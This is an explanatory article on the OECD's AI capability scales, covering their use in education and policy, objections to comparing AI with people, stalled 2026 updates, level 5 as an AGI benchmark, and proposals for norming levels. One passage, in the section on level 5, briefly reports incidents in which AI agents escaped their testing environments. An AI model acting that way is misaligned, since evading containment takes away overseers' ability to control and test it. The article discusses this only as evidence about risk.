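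The paper cites the beta indicators as background, but its case study relies on research about writing and on what tools like ChatGPT can do. The language scale could have helped, because it requires grammatically correct language at level 2 but an appropriate reading of context, which a writer needs to address a particular audience, only at level 4. A rating of 3 would therefore support handing over transcription well before composition. It would not settle whether schools should do so, and Fuster Rabella says that an analysis of AI's capabilities cannot determine what is worth teaching.

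For the longer term, the paper divides human capabilities into three groups: common ones that people mostly acquire without school, such as speech and movement; basic ones, such as reading and arithmetic; and professional ones, such as medicine or plumbing. If AI advances fastest in the common group, schools can keep much of what they teach now and try to bring more people to a higher level. If it advances fastest in the basic and professional groups, the purpose of schooling comes into question. The nine scales do not follow these divisions. The language scale, for example, covers both speech, which children learn at home, and writing, which they learn at school, so one could not tell from a higher language rating which scenario was coming true.

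In September 2024, before the OECD had finalised its ratings, the project tried out the most disruptive scenario at a workshop with the US National Academies. Science education scholars imagined a world in which AI did much of the scientific and technical work. They concluded that schools should teach all students how scientists establish knowledge and which questions science cannot answer, rather than mainly preparing future scientists.

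### Use by governments

The OECD hopes governments will use the scales to implement laws such as the European Union's AI Act. It has also suggested mapping exposure by region so that governments can direct help where it is needed. No government is known to have based a decision on the scales or the Gap index. NRAT (2026), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, announced the exposure paper in July 2026, but its notice only summarises the findings.

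## The case for comparing AI with people, and the objections

The OECD compares AI with human abilities because policymakers already understand those abilities and because they change slowly. It also argues that the comparison offers a way to define human-level AI and shows where new tests are needed. Stanford University's AI Index and the engineering consortium MLCommons instead report AI's progress in benchmark scores alone. Most of the objections to the OECD's approach come from research on AI evaluation in general, not from critics of these particular scales.

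### Familiar words and what they imply

The OECD team's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. A minister cannot tell from this number whether o1 could negotiate a contract. It is much easier to understand that robots in 2024 could put toy blocks in a container but could not reliably set a table.

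Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, also find benchmark scores uninformative, and compare them to a high jumper's success rate. If she has cleared 85% of her attempts, nobody can predict her next jump without knowing how high the bar was each time. But if the best height she can clear is two metres, she will almost certainly fail at three. A level on a capability scale is meant to allow the same kind of prediction as the height.

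But Prunty and colleagues also warn that applying human tests to AI invites anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Designers of human tests take for granted basic abilities that nearly all adults share, but machines may lack them. A model may pass a test of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want, because its training data contained similar questions, and then fail in a new situation.

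The word "metacognition" carries the same risk. In the OECD summary, AI systems at level 2 "monitor their own understanding". An LLM might report low confidence only because it has learned that questions of a certain kind are often hard, without checking its own reasoning. That shortcut fails when a question looks easy but isn't. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the metacognition scale, acknowledge that it is hard to tell metacognition from such shortcuts, in people as well as in AI.

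The chapter on the social interaction scale warns against seeing social understanding where there is none, but it also attributes AI's generic reassurances to "deficient emotion self-regulation", which implies that the system has emotions to regulate.

Franceschelli and Musolesi say that rating creativity in machines may eventually require different dimensions from those used for people. The lower levels of their scale mostly describe whether a system's output is valuable, new and surprising. The upper levels also concern the system itself, and level 5 requires "full agency" and goals of its own. A program that wrote bestsellers whenever a publisher asked would not reach level 5. That requirement may fit human creativity, but a government worried about novelists' incomes would care about the books the program could produce.

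The OECD takes some precautions. It uses "capabilities" for AI and "abilities" for people, though it explains the distinction only in a note, and it describes level 5 as performance that "simulates" human abilities. The sample tasks are a better safeguard, because "unloading a dishwasher" implies much less about a machine's inner workings than "social perception" does. A policymaker who reads the tasks gets most of the benefit of the human comparison, with less risk of assuming that the machine works the way a person does.

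The team's own summary is less careful. *From PISA to AI* describes AI as "still well behind humans across all scales". AI is behind on the full range of each ability, but the planning programs at level 2 of problem solving already outperform people at logistics.

### Why stable abilities do not guarantee stable scales

When AI systems reach the top scores on a benchmark, it goes out of date and researchers replace it with a harder one. Human abilities are "relatively fixed over time", according to the OECD, so scales based on them should remain useful until AI surpasses the full human range.

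In a February 2026 comment on the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission forum, Edgar Prieto Sarrat suggested that policymakers also monitor how people's capabilities change with long-term use of AI, including whether they keep skills that software has partly taken over. If many adults stopped practising a skill, AI could overtake the average adult without improving. This would hardly affect Level 5, which refers to everything people can do, but it would affect any comparison with average performance.

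A more basic problem with the argument is that human abilities fix only the top of each scale. The experts ordered the levels below it by how hard they are for AI, which depends on the technology. A new method could make a level 4 task easy while a level 3 task stayed hard, even if human abilities had not changed.

The scale for knowledge, learning and memory includes scientific research among its sample tasks for level 5, and housework and supporting the elderly among those for level 4. Some research needs only a computer, whereas housework needs a capable robot, so AI may not master these tasks in the order of the levels.

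The problem-solving scale does not necessarily place harder problems at higher levels. The OECD chapter on the scales defines the levels largely by how a problem is presented. Level 1 covers fully specified problems like those on standard tests, level 2 covers problems stated in a field's usual concepts, and level 3 covers word problems in everyday language. Levels 4 and 5 add common sense, rapport with people and messy situations in which someone must first work out what the problem is. A precisely stated question in advanced mathematics would be at level 1 or 2 because of its form, even if few people could answer it.

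Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the scale, included the complexity of expert knowledge among its four dimensions. But they thought the hardest remaining challenges were common sense and social reasoning, so they built the upper levels around those. An AI system could therefore advance from textbook exercises to research-level mathematics without leaving the lower levels. A rating that stayed the same despite that progress would confuse the non-specialists for whom the OECD designed the scales.

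Newer test results are a reason to rate LLMs again. The experts in 2024 thought LLMs too brittle to rate above level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored 85% to 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the relevant field average about 70%. High scores on such questions cannot show that LLMs are equally reliable in the daily practice of medicine or engineering, and they do not measure the social reasoning in level 3.

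The rating for manipulation could stay the same even if the type of machine changed. The 2024 rating was based on robotic arms that do specific, well-defined tasks. A robot that ran a general-purpose model might be much easier to move from one task to another, even if each task was still at level 2. The OECD expects level 2 robots to affect jobs wherever a firm can standardise the objects and surroundings.

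### What happened to the 2026 updates

Even stable scales are of little use if the ratings are out of date. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 work through a problem step by step before answering. The OECD left them for the update due at the beginning of 2026. Its experts had judged only an early preview of o1, which they still considered too brittle for level 3 on the problem-solving scale.

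Besides the expert survey and the workshop on missing tests, the OECD planned a study of research plans in 2026 to identify which capabilities might soon improve sharply. Early that year, the call for evidence still listed keeping the indicators current as one of the team's two priorities for the year.

The other priority, linking the indicators to jobs, produced the occupational database in April and the Gap index in May. But in June 2026 the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition of the ratings, and none is known to have appeared since. There are also no published results from the expert survey, the workshop or the study of possible breakthroughs. The public ratings therefore predate almost all of the progress in reasoning models.

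### Level 5 as a yardstick for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Company leaders disagree about how near it is, and the OECD wants policymakers to be able to check their claims. Google DeepMind defines superhuman AGI as a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks, a definition the OECD criticises as too abstract to measure. The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

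One advantage is that success in a single area cannot establish that AI matches human ability overall. If a company announced AGI because its system excelled at mathematics, the nine scales would show how much of human ability that achievement did not cover.

As a definition of AGI, though, the benchmark is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it includes physical skill, which the usual meaning of AGI does not. An AI that matched people at every kind of thinking and social contact would still fail if robots could not help someone get dressed. The benchmark is too lenient because each rating reflects the best system of any type. Nine separate machines could each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being generally intelligent. To rule this out, the OECD would have to rate a single system on all nine scales.

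Level 5 would come very late as a warning, because AI can transform an industry long before reaching it. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out that many jobs only require abilities from the lower end of the scales. AI can also become dangerous long before level 5. An agent does not need human-level eyesight or dexterity to escape its testing environment, and the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that incidents in which agents did so have intensified debate about the risks.

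Risk also depends on how a system tends to behave, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) discusses how to measure these "propensities". The OECD's scales mostly leave behaviour out, and the robotic intelligence scale handles it awkwardly. Level 5 requires robots to refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines, so a robot with every human skill but no scruples would fall short of that level, even though it would be more dangerous than one that met the requirement.

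The OECD partly answers this objection by saying that the indicators can help clarify which levels should raise ethical or safety concerns, for example when AI acts autonomously in warfare or health care. Knowing those levels would be more useful to a regulator than waiting for level 5, but the OECD has not yet named them, so a low rating is still weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Which humans the ratings refer to

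The OECD says that every scale would ideally rest on formal tests that both people and AI have taken, but many areas have no such tests. The OECD regards this gap as a reason to have the scales, because researchers can use them to see which tests to build. The gap also means that most of the comparison with people rests on expert descriptions of human ability rather than measurements.

The human standard differs between scales. Level 5 of the vision scale requires performance equal to human vision, which most people have. The standard for manipulation is "a skilled human". On the creativity scale, level 4 means matching the general population and level 5 means matching "world-class human creators", so nearly everyone would fall short of "human equivalence". The OECD acknowledges that the scales vary between average and expert performance, and plans either to make them consistent or to explain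 the differences.

Romero and colleagues point out that AI researchers often compare AI with whichever people are easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online volunteers. A model that scored 60% on GPQA Diamond would be below human level if compared with experts, but would probably score well above the average adult.

Better baselines would not fix every problem with AI tests. Lee Tiedrich notes in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026) that tests often fail to predict performance in real use, because the scores are inflated or the test conditions differ from real ones. Still, two proposals that Hernández-Orallo has worked on would make the comparison with people more reliable.

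### Rating the task instead of the machine

Unlike the other scales, Hernández-Orallo and Chen's metacognition scale describes how much metacognition a task demands, without mentioning AI or people. They considered three kinds of demand: monitoring one's own strategy and progress, judging how likely one is to know something, and recognising which information a problem supplies and which is missing.

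They then estimated the demands of each question in three existing benchmarks. One tests whether a model can identify the information needed to answer a question, another whether it can tell that a fact is unknowable, and the third whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. Comparing LLMs' results with these estimates showed the level of demand at which the models began to fail. They also used general benchmarks to check that they were measuring metacognition and not just overall difficulty.

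This makes the scale less anthropomorphic, because someone can judge what a task requires without deciding how a machine does it. The judgement is still hard, and many readers would swap the levels of two of the examples. At level 1, a robot has to adapt a soup recipe for lactose-intolerant guests, obtain the ingredients and estimate the cooking time. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to a colleague.

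Prunty and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, extend the idea to whole jobs. They used an LLM to rate benchmark questions for their demands on 18 cognitive capabilities, then profiled six AI systems from their answers. They also had 410 employees in six fields rate how much each capability mattered in their work. The researchers argue that workers may be poor judges of AI but know what their own jobs require, and that those requirements change far more slowly than the technology, so when a new model appears, only its profile needs updating.

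Using an LLM to rate questions that will test LLMs is somewhat circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the LLM only applies rules written by human experts. A larger limitation is that the employees rated importance, not difficulty. If memory is very important in a job, the method gives more weight to an AI system's memory, but it cannot show whether that memory is good enough for the job. The OECD's Gap index does compare AI with a required level, although its levels are rougher.

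### Norming the levels on the world's population

Even demand ratings leave open what a level means in human terms. Romero and colleagues want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that could succeed at it. They propose the formula

**L = −log_B(p)**

where L is the level, p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

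No test has sampled the whole world, so the researchers estimated p. They started with questions from five sources with human results, including PISA and TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. For each question, they told an LLM who had taken the test and how many had succeeded, then asked it to estimate the success rate for all of humanity.

They checked the method on results they already knew by giving LLMs the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the rate for the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the LLMs made the ranking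 of TIMSS questions worse. This is a serious weakness in a method intended for the whole world, and Romero and colleagues report that errors grow with cultural distance.

Their results still matter to the OECD because they suggest that the steps between expert-assigned levels can differ greatly in size. For attention, each step up the scale divided the estimated share of people who succeeded by about 17. The factor was 6.7 for metacognition. For comprehension it was close to 1, so questions labelled as more demanding were barely harder for people. The OECD has not calibrated its own levels in this way, which is another reason to be cautious about totals in the Gap index.

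Norming would give "human level" a precise meaning, but Romero and colleagues warn that a common scale may encourage anthropomorphism. They stress that their levels measure the probability of success at a task, not sentience or agency. They used only text questions, so the method does not yet extend to vision or robotics. The scale also has an upper limit, because a problem that nobody can solve has no level. With a base of 10 and a world population of about 8 billion, a problem that only one person could solve would be just below level 10.
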